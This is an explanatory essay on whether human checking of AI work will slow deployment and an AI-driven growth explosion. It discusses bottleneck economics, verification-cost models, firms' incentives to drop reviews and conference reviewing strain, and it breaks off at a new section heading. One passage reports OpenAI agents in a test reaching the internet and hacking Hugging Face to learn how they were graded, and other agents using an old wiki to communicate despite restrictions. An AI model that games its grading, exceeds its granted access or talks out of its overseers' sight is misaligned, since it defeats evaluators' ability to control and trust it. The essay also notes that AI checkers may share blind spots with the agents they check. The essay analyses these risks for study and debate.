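# Will human oversight limit the deployment of AI, and could it slow an AI-driven growth explosion?

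## Supervised AI, autonomous AI and the idea of a growth singularity

The actions or outputs of supervised AI take effect only after a person has approved or checked them. Autonomous AI acts without a person's approval, though people may set its goals and be able to stop it. Some economists and AI researchers take seriously the forecast that AI will make economic growth accelerate far beyond anything in history. The extreme version is a growth singularity, in which the growth rate keeps rising so fast that economic output in a model becomes infinite at a finite date. People check AI systems' work at human speed, however fast the systems become, so keeping these checks across the economy could hold back the acceleration. If firms drop the checks, other slow tasks might or might not hold it back instead.

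### Four ways to run a software agent

An AI agent is a program, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment, such as editing files or clicking through websites. Suppose a software firm gives an agent the job of fixing a fault in its payment page. The agent has to read the code, change it, test the change and put the new version in front of customers. The firm could arrange this in four ways:

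- A programmer approves each action. The agent proposes an edit and waits, then proposes to run a test and waits again.
- A programmer checks the finished work. The agent works alone on a copy of the code, and the programmer reads the whole change before it goes live.
- A programmer steps in only when alerted. Changes that pass automatic tests go live at once, and the agent calls for a person if a test fails or if it needs to touch customer records.
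- Nobody approves or checks anything. The agent puts its changes live and repairs its own mistakes, while the firm keeps a log and an off-switch.

AI is supervised when a person approves each step or checks the finished work, because nothing reaches a customer before a person has looked at it. Under the alert system, a person supervises only the flagged cases, and the agent is autonomous in the rest. Without approval or checks, the agent is autonomous in every case.

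Oversight is broader than supervision. It covers any arrangement that lets people check, steer or stop an AI system, so the firm with only a log and an off-switch still has some oversight. Review means that a person checks a single action or output. Verification means that a person or a machine establishes that an output is what was wanted. The automatic tests in the example verify code without any review. A programmer who clicks "approve" without reading the code has formally reviewed it but has not verified it.

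Engineers have ranked such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort AI agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their "approver" is close to the programmer who waits for alerts, because the agent turns to that person only when it gets stuck or needs approval for something consequential. Their "observer" can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. They also allow the "user" to be another AI system. Under the definitions used here, however, an AI model whose code is checked only by a second AI model is not supervised, because no person has checked the code.

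Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it ask before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple chore. The software firm could therefore use the same model in all four arrangements. Better models may tempt the firm to loosen its checks, but capability tests alone do not show how firms will deploy a model.

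### Bottlenecks and substitution

Say the repair takes ten hours, one of which a programmer spends on review. Review is then 10% of the time the job needs. If AI makes the other nine hours instant, the job still takes one hour, so it gets at most 10 times faster. For a smaller improvement, in which everything except review becomes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole job is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s).

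When s is 10, the job gets 5.3 times faster and review takes up 53% of the remaining time. When s is 100, the job gets 9.2 times faster and review takes up 92%. Raising s from 100 to a million adds less than 1 to that multiple, because review has become a bottleneck, or weak link, which is a task whose slow supply limits total output however plentiful everything else becomes. Hiring ten more reviewers lets the firm finish more repairs in a day, but each repair still takes an hour. To go faster than that, the firm has to shorten review or drop it. If review took 1% of the original time, the job could get at most 100 times faster.

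This arithmetic assumes that nothing can substitute for review. In a whole economy, people can often replace a scarce thing with more of something else, and economists measure how easily they do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one good falls by 1% relative to another, and buyers respond by raising the relative quantity they buy of it by 0.5%, σ is 0.5. If they raise it by 2%, σ is 2. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, give left and right shoes as the limiting case in which σ is zero, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, which is why people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory-made and handmade goods are easy to substitute for each other, and buyers shifted their spending towards factory goods as these became plentiful.

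The standard formula for combining many tasks into one output has the name constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + … + aₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is total output, each X is the amount of one task that gets done, and each a is that task's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply a version of this formula to all of GDP, with machines doing the tasks already automated and people doing the rest.

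In an example with just two tasks, review has a weight of 0.1 and everything else has a weight of 0.9. Both tasks start at 1, so output starts at 1. Review then stays fixed while everything else multiplies.

| Amount of everything else | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
| 10,000 times | 10.0 | 3,981 | 8,118 |
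| Without limit | 10 | No limit | No limit |
| 100 times, with no review at all | 0 | 0 | 81 |

The σ = 0.5 column repeats the numbers for the repair job because the CES formula reduces to the same expression there. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarce task sets a ceiling on output. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes a product (here, review to the power 0.1 times everything else to the power 0.9). Output still falls to zero if a task vanishes, but it can grow without limit as long as some of each task gets done. When σ is above 1, the economy can do without the scarce task.

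The ceiling on output depends heavily on how far σ lies below 1. With the same weights, the ceiling is about 2.2 times the starting output if σ is 0.25 and a billion times if σ is 0.9. Showing that σ is less than 1 therefore proves that a ceiling exists, but not that it will limit growth within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

### The Baumol effect

The best-known example of a bottleneck in a real economy is a string quartet. In a 1966 book quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen observed that nobody has managed to perform a 45-minute Schubert quartet with much less than three hours of labour (four players for 45 minutes each).

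Marginal Revolution's *The Baumol Effect* (2019) gives figures for a similar case. Performing Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 took four people 40 minutes in both 1826 and 2010, or about 2.66 hours of labour. Over that period, the average hourly wage of an American production worker, after inflation, rose from $1.14 to $26.44, because most other work had become far more productive. Musicians can take other jobs, so their pay has to keep up. At those wages, the labour in one performance cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, about 23 times as much. The quartet did not become less affordable, because listeners' wages had also risen.

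The Baumol effect is the tendency of slow-improving activities to take a growing share of spending, which holds back overall growth. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) modelled this slowdown in an economy with two activities. Output per worker is constant in one and grows at a steady rate in the other. If people consume the two products in fixed proportions, workers have to keep moving into the stagnant activity, and the economy's growth rate falls towards zero. With half the workers starting in each activity and productivity in the improving one rising by 2% a year, the economy initially grows at 1% a year. After a century, 88% of the workers are in the stagnant activity and growth has fallen to about 0.24%.

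This argument depends heavily on the assumption of fixed proportions. Baumol recognised that customers may instead give up a service as its relative cost rises, and he cited stately homes and hand-worked furniture as cases where this had largely happened. An activity with slow productivity growth holds back overall growth only if people still want it once it becomes expensive, because other things are poor substitutes for it.

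### Explosive growth, singularities and one-time gains

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Explosive growth means that world output grows about ten times faster than it does today, or roughly 30% a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level, so that recovery from a disaster does not count. At 30% a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years and grows roughly 500,000-fold in half a century. This is still exponential growth, so output is finite at every date.

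In a growth singularity the growth rate itself rises with output. Let output Y start at 1, and let the growth rate always equal 2% times the level of output:

growth rate of Y = 0.02 × Y, which gives Y = 1 / (1 − 0.02t) after t years.

At first this economy looks the same as one growing at a steady 2%. Output doubles to 2 after 25 years, when the growth rate reaches 4%, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25. Growth passes 30% a year shortly before year 47. The successive doubling times add up to 50 years, so output becomes infinite at year 50.

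The link between output and growth does not have to be that tight. Aghion and colleagues show that any positive feedback of this kind, however weak, makes output infinite at a finite date. If the growth rate were 2% times output raised to the power 0.1, this would happen in year 500. They call this a "Type II" growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date.

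An economist might write down such an equation because AI could let an economy turn extra output into extra labour. Today a richer economy can build more machines, but it cannot manufacture more workers or researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace human labour would remove that restriction. Extra output would pay for more AI workers, some of them doing research, and these would raise output by more than was spent on them. Trammell and Korinek point out that basic physics rules out infinite output, but that growth could follow such a curve for a while, until land, energy or some other limit intervenes.

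AI could raise output a lot without starting such a process. The gain may be a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output, rather than a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If AI makes everything 10% more productive over a decade in an economy growing at 2% a year, growth runs at about 3% for those ten years and then returns to 2%, leaving the country 10% richer than it would have been. If growth instead rose to 3% for good, the country would be 63% richer after 50 years than if it had stayed at 2%, and the gap would still be widening. Aghion and colleagues find that when σ is below 1, a single round of automation in research typically yields only a level effect, because the remaining human researchers become the scarce input.

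A level effect and a singularity can look alike in growth statistics for years. A tenfold level effect, the largest possible in the repair example, would push annual growth above 30% if the whole economy received it within nine years. Erdil and Besiroglu include such temporary surges among their routes to explosive growth, so growth can be explosive without approaching a singularity.

### What agents can do in late 2026, and where opinion divides

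METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In early 2026 the longest horizon on software tasks was about five hours, and the next leading model reached roughly twelve. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

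AI lags on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Most agents in use are still not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and autonomy scales.

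Four views of what comes next differ on two questions. The first is whether oversight binds, meaning whether AI would spread faster or produce more if people checked less of its work. Some expect human checking to set the pace of deployment. Others expect autonomous systems to outpace supervised ones and the checks to be abandoned. The second question is whether something else would limit growth if oversight did not. Some economists think growth will stay slow even with autonomous AI because other human tasks will hold it back, while others think AI will take over those tasks too and growth will explode. The answers may also change with time. Jones considers an acceleration distinctly possible but expects weak links to delay the large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

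## The view that human checking will set the pace

People cannot check work as fast as machines can produce it, and unchecked work may be useless or harmful. On this view, human attention becomes the scarce input in an AI economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) develop this argument most fully in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do). They call verification the ultimate weak link and argue that even if AI did 99% of the work, the last 1% of essential human oversight would hold back a singularity. However, their claim is mainly about how much of AI's output will be useful, and they do not expect firms to wait for the checkers.

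### Two costs and four zones

The model lines up all the tasks in an economy from 0, the easiest for a machine, to 1, the hardest. Having an AI agent do task i costs

c_A(i) = i / K_C,

where K_C is computing power multiplied by the knowledge that machines can draw on. Firms give a task to an agent when this cost is below the wage, w. If w is 1 and K_C is 0.4, agents are cheaper than people on the easiest 40% of tasks. Once K_C reaches 1, they are cheaper on all of them.

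Checking the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm.

Here t_fb is the "feedback latency", the time it takes to learn the true outcome. This is milliseconds for code that will not compile and years for a venture capital investment. S_nm is the stock of human experience, which lowers the cost because an experienced person can often foresee how a slow task will turn out. Latency matters even when the output takes ten minutes to read, because whoever signs it off is answerable for it until the true outcome is known.

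A firm pays for a check only if it costs less than a budget, B, so it checks the tasks whose latency is below B × S_nm / w. If that limit is six months, halving the experience, S_nm, cuts it to three.

The two costs divide tasks into four zones:

| | People can afford to check the result | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent is cheaper** | Safe industrial zone, such as images and short pieces of code | Runaway risk zone, such as a huge AI-written code base that nobody can afford to read line by line |
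| **A person is cheaper** | Artisan zone, such as fixing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone, such as choosing which new company to back |

As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Suppose that people can feasibly check 60% of tasks at every level of difficulty. When agents do 40% of all tasks, 24% are automated and checkable and 16% are automated and uncheckable. When agents do everything, these shares rise to 60% and 40%. The automated and uncheckable share becomes 2.5 times as large, even though people are no worse at checking.

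Catalini and colleagues call the checkable part the verifiable share, s_v. They first define it as a share of all tasks, which rises from 24% to 60% in this example. When they calculate the damage that unchecked agents do, they use s_v to mean the checkable share of the agents' own work, which stays at 60%.

### A cap on safe deployment

An unchecked agent does no harm if it does what people wanted. The model therefore includes alignment, τ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well agents' behaviour matches human intentions. If L_a is the amount of work agents do, the damage is

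X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a.

Catalini and colleagues call X_A a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it). One of their examples is a program that passes every functional test but contains a hidden security flaw. The program seems useful until someone exploits the flaw, and making it takes real resources.

If society will tolerate damage of at most X̄, this formula puts a cap on deployment:

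L_a ≤ X̄ / ((1 − τ)(1 − s_v)).

With τ = 0.9 and X̄ = 1, the cap is 50 units of agent work when people can check 80% of it, and 20 units when they can check only 50%. The amount of checked work falls proportionally more, from 40 units to 10.

Better alignment raises the cap as much as better checking does. Raising either τ from 0.9 to 0.99 or s_v from 0.8 to 0.98 lifts a cap of 50 to 500. So even within this model, human checking sets the pace only as long as nobody can make agents much more trustworthy.

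The cap is also a recommendation, because Catalini and colleagues think markets will not impose it on their own. They write that the verification bottleneck "does not stop deployment" and that firms will deploy AI without the checks. The result could be what they call a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while hidden failures pile up.

### Why the checks may wear away

Catalini and colleagues call today's arrangement, with a human in the loop, unstable. One reason is that people learn to check work by first doing it. In their "Missing Junior Loop", experience grows with time spent on ordinary work (T_m) and on deliberate practice (T_sim), and a fraction d of it fades each year. It settles at

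S_nm = (T_m + T_sim) / d.

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on ordinary work and 10% on practice, and lose 5% of their experience each year. Their stock of experience then settles at 10. If automation cuts ordinary work to 10% of their time, the stock settles at 4. At an unchanged wage, every check then costs 2.5 times as much. As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and others that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms. The finding fits the first step of the argument, but it does not show that these workers would have become good checkers or that nobody will train them another way.

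The loss would also be slow. At a 5% fade rate, half of the fall from 10 to 4 would take about 14 years. The length of the tasks agents can finish has been doubling in months, so over the next few years a lack of juniors probably matters much less than the growth of AI itself.

The experts who remain face what Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an agent, the correction becomes training data, and the next agent needs less correcting. Lawyers as a group might do better by keeping their knowledge to themselves, but each of them gains by selling it, because a competitor will probably sell the same knowledge anyway.

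Firms have a reason to skip even checks that are worth making. Suppose an unchecked job causes $100 of expected damage, and a $30 check would prevent that damage. A firm that pays for only a fifth of the damage saves $10 by skipping the check, and everyone else loses $80. Competition can add to the pressure to skip checks, but the firm would gain even without a rival.

Alignment also decays in the model unless people maintain it. It settles at T_nm / (T_nm + ηΔm), where T_nm is the time people spend on steering and checking, Δm is the gap between the share of tasks agents can do and the share people can check, and η is how sensitive agents are to that gap. With η = 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 0.56 if people spend half their time on oversight and at 0.2 if they spend a tenth. This equation is a guess about how AI systems behave, with no measured value for η. If developers make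 agents more reliable as they make them more capable, alignment could rise while the gap widens.

### How much rests on assumption

Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing as given, and do not work out how these would affect each other. In a real economy, a shortage of checkers would raise their pay, attract more people to the job and reward anyone who found a cheaper way to check. They also do not estimate s_v or τ for any industry or fit a growth path to data. The model therefore cannot show whether weak checking would hold growth to 3% a year or to 30%.

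The widening gap between the cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it follows from how the paper's formulas are written. Computing power lowers the cost of doing a task but does not appear in the basic formula for checking it. The paper allows for monitoring tools that make checks faster, but treats them as something society must choose to invest in. If ordinary progress in AI also makes checking cheaper, the gap need not widen.

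Even the effect of experience on the cost of checking is uncertain. More experience makes checking cheaper in the basic model, but more expensive in an extension where Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise more than in proportion to their experience. If pay rises with experience to the power 1.5, for example, doubling experience raises the cost of a check by 41%. Taken literally, the extension implies that losing experience would make checks cheaper, whereas the argument about missing juniors depends on checks becoming more expensive.

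The model also applies a stricter standard to agents than to people. Human work counts towards output whether or not anyone can check it, while agents' work counts only if someone can. But a company that cannot judge an agent's five-year strategy cannot judge a human manager's either, and companies still hire managers. People produced two of the disasters that Catalini and colleagues cite as failures of verification, thalidomide and the complex debt securities sold before the 2008 crash. There are still reasons to be stricter with agents, since a firm can dismiss or sue a manager, and thousands of copies of one agent can make the same mistake on the same day.

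The most important gap for the question of a growth singularity is between the paper's words and its equations. Catalini and colleagues write that verification strictly caps the value society gets from AI. But they combine human steering and checking with measurable work, which is done by people or by agents whose output people can check, using a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1:

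effective labour = (human steering and checking)^(1 − α) × (measurable work)^α.

Here α is the weight of measurable work. When σ is 1, a scarce input slows growth but doesn't cap output. To get a cap, Catalini and colleagues would have to assume that σ is below 1, and they offer no evidence on its value.

Unchecked work does not change the model's long-run growth rate either, as long as s_v and τ hold steady. The number of agents in the model is proportional to capital, so the damage uses up a fixed fraction of capital each year, just as wear and tear does. If people save a constant share of output, the damage leaves them poorer at every date but does not change the long-run growth rate. The model has no singularity even if people check everything, because human time is the only research input in its equation for new knowledge. Letting AI do research could make a singularity possible, and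 limits on checking would then have to be strong enough to prevent it by themselves.

### Checks that need no person

One objection is that machines can do the checking too. The clearest case is mathematics, where researchers can write a proof in a language called Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI model found it.

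Anthropic's AI model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the long version and five weeks to read the short one. Nobody has to read either to know that the theorem holds, because Lean checks the proof automatically. People do have to make sure that the statement proved in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, but this only requires reading a few definitions, however long the proof is.

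Catalini and colleagues accept this. They class mathematical proofs and protein folding as "easy verification", meaning work that takes much less effort to check than to understand fully. In their model, a check that a machine can do no longer counts as human verification and becomes ordinary automated work. Their thesis is therefore partly true by definition, because only checks that machines cannot yet do can form the bottleneck. The substantive question is how many of these checks will remain and how valuable the work that depends on them will be.

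Their stronger reply is that an AI model checking another model's work may miss the same errors, because models with similar designs and training data may have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 5% of jobs. A checker that misses 10% of these errors lets through 0.5% of jobs with a serious error. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60%, it lets through 3%, and the firm may feel just as safe. Catalini and colleagues represent this by multiplying η by a penalty, κ_corr. They assume, without measuring it, that this penalty is much greater than 1 when AI checks AI.

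The reply does not work against Lean, which applies fixed rules and is not trained on the agent's data. It is stronger where checking requires judgment. Automatic tests can show that a repaired payment page charges the right amount, but not that the firm asked for the right repair. Even there, it matters how much an AI checker's blind spots reduce its reliability. A firm can limit the effect by using models from different developers, adding mechanical tests and having people review a sample. Human reviewers also miss errors, so an AI checker with some blind spots could still be better than the person it replaces.

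Sampling also weakens the claim that human checking has to grow with AI's output. If 5% of an agent's outputs are faulty, checking 1,000 of them at random will estimate this rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, whether the agent produced 100,000 outputs or 100 million. But a sample that small will almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in a million jobs, so sampling suits customer emails better than power stations. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect sampling to replace exhaustive checks. In an article about their paper, MIT Sloan also recommends tools that monitor outputs and bring people back in when needed. Under arrangements like these, AI works mostly autonomously.

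### A conference short of reviewers

Reviewers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are under this kind of strain. Its organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and could expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. In early November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, even if only one member reads each paper. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also grew, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

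STOC responded with rules that it calls experiments. No author may appear on more than five submissions. Submissions name their authors and are public from the start. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human presenter and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, but STOC wants reviewers to use it to support their own judgment, not replace it.

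This is good evidence that human review can become scarce very quickly when AI makes work easy to produce. One way to respond, as the video rule does, is to make authors spend some of their own time on each submission. AI can help prepare the slides, but a person has to understand the paper well enough to present it.

The example is weaker evidence that human checking limits progress. STOC requires authors to post each paper publicly before the submission deadline, so other researchers can read and use a result months before the committee decides whether to endorse it. Part of the shortage would also remain even if machines checked every proof perfectly, because a conference has a limited number of talks and its members want to choose the ones most worth hearing. It is too early to judge the new rules, as authors will not hear the committee's decisions until February 2027.

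### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge and change to be slow, but for broader reasons. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word isn't meant to play AI down. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

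They expect the large economic effects to take decades. New methods, useful products and widespread adoption each advance at their own pace, and a breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first. For example, once a model can read medical scans well, someone still has to build a product that works with a hospital's records, and the hospital has to buy it, train its staff and reorganise the work around it. Checking the model's readings is one of several delays, so instant checks would not remove the others. This longer timeline is the main difference from Catalini and colleagues, who wrote in February 2026 that AI would transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months.

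Narayanan and Kapoor predict that controlling AI will take up a growing share of people's jobs. They use "control" to mean oversight in general, not just supervision, so their forecast could come true even if most AI is autonomous. Evidence that firms are dropping approvals would not refute it.

They present all this as the middle of the range of likely outcomes, without giving probabilities. The original essay rejects "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI advances too quickly for society to adapt. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis and explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between it and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

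In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) says more openly than before that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI). He thinks people should take that possibility seriously. He also expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, but argues that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition matters here because most forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI doing AI research. Someone who thinks this is likely can agree with Narayanan about how past technologies spread and still reject his forecast.

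The claim that control needs no technical breakthrough was also challenged in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during a test, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. Many AI safety researchers treated these incidents as an alignment crisis, while Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. The incidents are weak evidence about how fast hospitals or banks will adopt AI, but they count against assuming that people keep control simply by setting rules, since the agents broke the rules they were given.

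## The view that autonomous systems will outpace supervised ones

On this view, firms that check their AI systems' work will lose business to competitors that don't. The argument is that AI works faster and more cheaply when nobody has to approve what it does, and that customers prefer the faster and cheaper supplier. Firms that check would then have to stop or lose sales, so autonomous systems would do a growing share of the work. Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to skip checks, but they regard this as a market failure. Others think autonomous systems will often be better at the work as well as faster and cheaper.

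### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen made an early version of the argument in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen was responding to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but lets the driver decide whether to take it. In Karnofsky's terms, a "tool" calculates which action would best serve some goal and explains the result to a person, while an "agent" makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Tool AI is a strict form of supervised AI, because a person approves and performs every action.

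Branwen's first argument is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a high-frequency trading program takes to make a decision, better software can at most double its speed, while a rival with no overseer has no such limit.

The overseer may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

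Trading and chess suit this argument unusually well because decisions take seconds or less and it's soon obvious who won. An hour of human review matters much less for a factory that will take three years to build. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

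The second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools that only answer questions. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to run can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also confine itself to giving advice, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This is a good argument against tools but a weaker one against supervision. A coding agent can still make all these choices on its own copy of the code and have a programmer check the finished work. It loses only what it could have learned by acting in the real world.

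In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues for a different kind of AI economy, made up of many AI services that each focus on a task such as translation, engineering design or the development of further services. Customers want the services, so he sees little practical reason to build a general agent that pursues its own goals. He considers human oversight valuable in design work, because finding out what people want is part of the job.

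Drexler accepts that competition will give AI direct control where speed is critical, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He doesn't expect the same for strategic decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose one quickly if necessary.

For research on AI itself, Drexler distinguishes three human roles. Participants work inside the process and may delay it, guides set objectives and assess results, and monitors watch for danger and can intervene. He argues that people can guide and monitor the research from outside the research loop without slowing it. Under the definitions used here, however, such research is autonomous, because nobody approves each result before the next step builds on it.

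Branwen and Drexler therefore disagree less about speed than their titles suggest. Both expect AI to run fast processes by itself. They disagree about the larger decisions, and how much human oversight limits a company depends largely on how many of these it faces. A company's directors can carefully consider ten new products a year. If AI lets a rival launch a thousand, the directors must either delegate most of the choices or accept a smaller range.

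### Who gains from autonomy

Branwen's point that an agent can do whatever a tool can, and more, has a counterpart in economics. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models an economy in which work consists of solving problems. Each person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone, from 0 to 1. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who try each problem first, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help when workers get stuck. If workers can solve 80% of problems alone and each request for help takes half a unit of a solver's time, one solver can support ten workers.

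AI agents in this model all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can try problems themselves ("co-workers") or give advice ("co-pilots"), while non-autonomous agents can only give advice. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more agents than people could ever use as advisers or team members.

They prove that total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise. When AI can only advise, some computing power stands idle because there are too few people to advise. They also prove that the least knowledgeable people earn more when AI can only advise, while the most knowledgeable earn more when it is autonomous.

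One of their illustrations has AI that can solve 85% of problems, requests for help that take half a unit of time, and people whose knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With three AI agents for every person, their formulas give the following results, where 1 is the value of one solved problem:

| | No AI | AI that can only advise | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
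| Pay of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Income of the agents' owners, per person in the economy | 0 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Total output per person | 0.69 | 0.87 | 3.26 |

The least knowledgeable person can solve no problems alone but can solve 85% of them with an AI adviser. If AI agents can only advise, there are more of them than people need, so their time is free and the person keeps the full 0.85 they earn. An autonomous agent could earn 0.85 by working alone, so a unit of its time costs 0.85. The same person needs half a unit, so they pay half of what they earn and keep only 0.43.

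The most knowledgeable person gains from autonomous AI by helping about 13 agents, each of which gets stuck on 15% of its problems. This person's role is like that of the programmer in the software firm, whom agents call only when something goes wrong. AI that can only advise competes with this person instead.

Autonomy nearly quadruples output in this example, but people earn less on average than they would if AI could only advise. The agents' owners receive all the extra output. Ide and Talamàs conclude that governments deciding whether to restrict autonomy face a trade-off between output and inequality.

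The comparison leaves out the main reason for supervising AI, which is to prevent harmful mistakes. In this model, an agent that fails to solve a problem produces nothing, but it never causes damage, such as deleting a customer's records. The comparison also assumes that supervised AI can only give advice, though most supervised AI can do more. An agent that drafts a whole contract and waits for a lawyer's signature does most of the work, so its output could be close to an autonomous agent's if the lawyer needs only a few minutes to review the draft.

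### When a firm drops review

Once unchecked work can do damage, a firm has to compare the cost of review with the damage that it prevents. A review is worth

fault rate × share of faults the reviewer catches × cost of a fault.

If 2% of an agent's outputs are faulty and a reviewer catches half of the faults, each review prevents 0.01 faults on average. A review is therefore worth $10 when a fault costs the firm $1,000 and $100 when a fault costs $10,000. If a review costs $30, the firm should drop reviews in the first case and keep them in the second. Reviews break even when a fault costs $3,000.

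Better AI raises this threshold. If only 0.2% of outputs are faulty, the same review is worth paying for only when a fault costs at least $30,000. Delay also raises the threshold. If customers would pay $20 more to get the work immediately, review effectively costs $50, and the threshold in the original example rises from $3,000 to $5,000.

Checking a random sample doesn't by itself make review worthwhile. When a fault costs $1,000, checking a tenth of the outputs costs $3 per output and prevents $1 of damage. The firm loses less than it would by checking everything, but each check still costs more than it saves.

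Reviewing only a sample of outputs can pay if the firm can identify the riskier ones. Suppose an automatic test flags the riskiest tenth of outputs, and these contain 60% of the faults. The fault rate among flagged outputs is then 12%, and reviewing one is worth $60. For every 1,000 outputs, checking only the flagged ones costs $3,000 and prevents $6,000 of damage, while checking them all costs $30,000 and prevents $10,000. If a fault costs $10,000, however, it pays to check everything, because reviewing even an unflagged output is worth about $44, more than the $30 it costs.

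A random sample can also reveal a larger problem. The firm might release outputs in batches of 10,000, with a bad software update raising the fault rate from 2% to 20% in one batch out of every hundred. Before releasing each batch, it checks 100 outputs for $3,000. The reviewer would find about one fault in a normal batch and about ten in a bad one, so the firm can nearly always tell the two apart. Stopping a bad batch prevents almost 1,800 extra faults. At $1,000 per fault, catching bad batches is worth about $17,000 per batch, averaged over all batches.

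Selective review can therefore make it more profitable to leave AI autonomous for most outputs.

### Price, speed and trust

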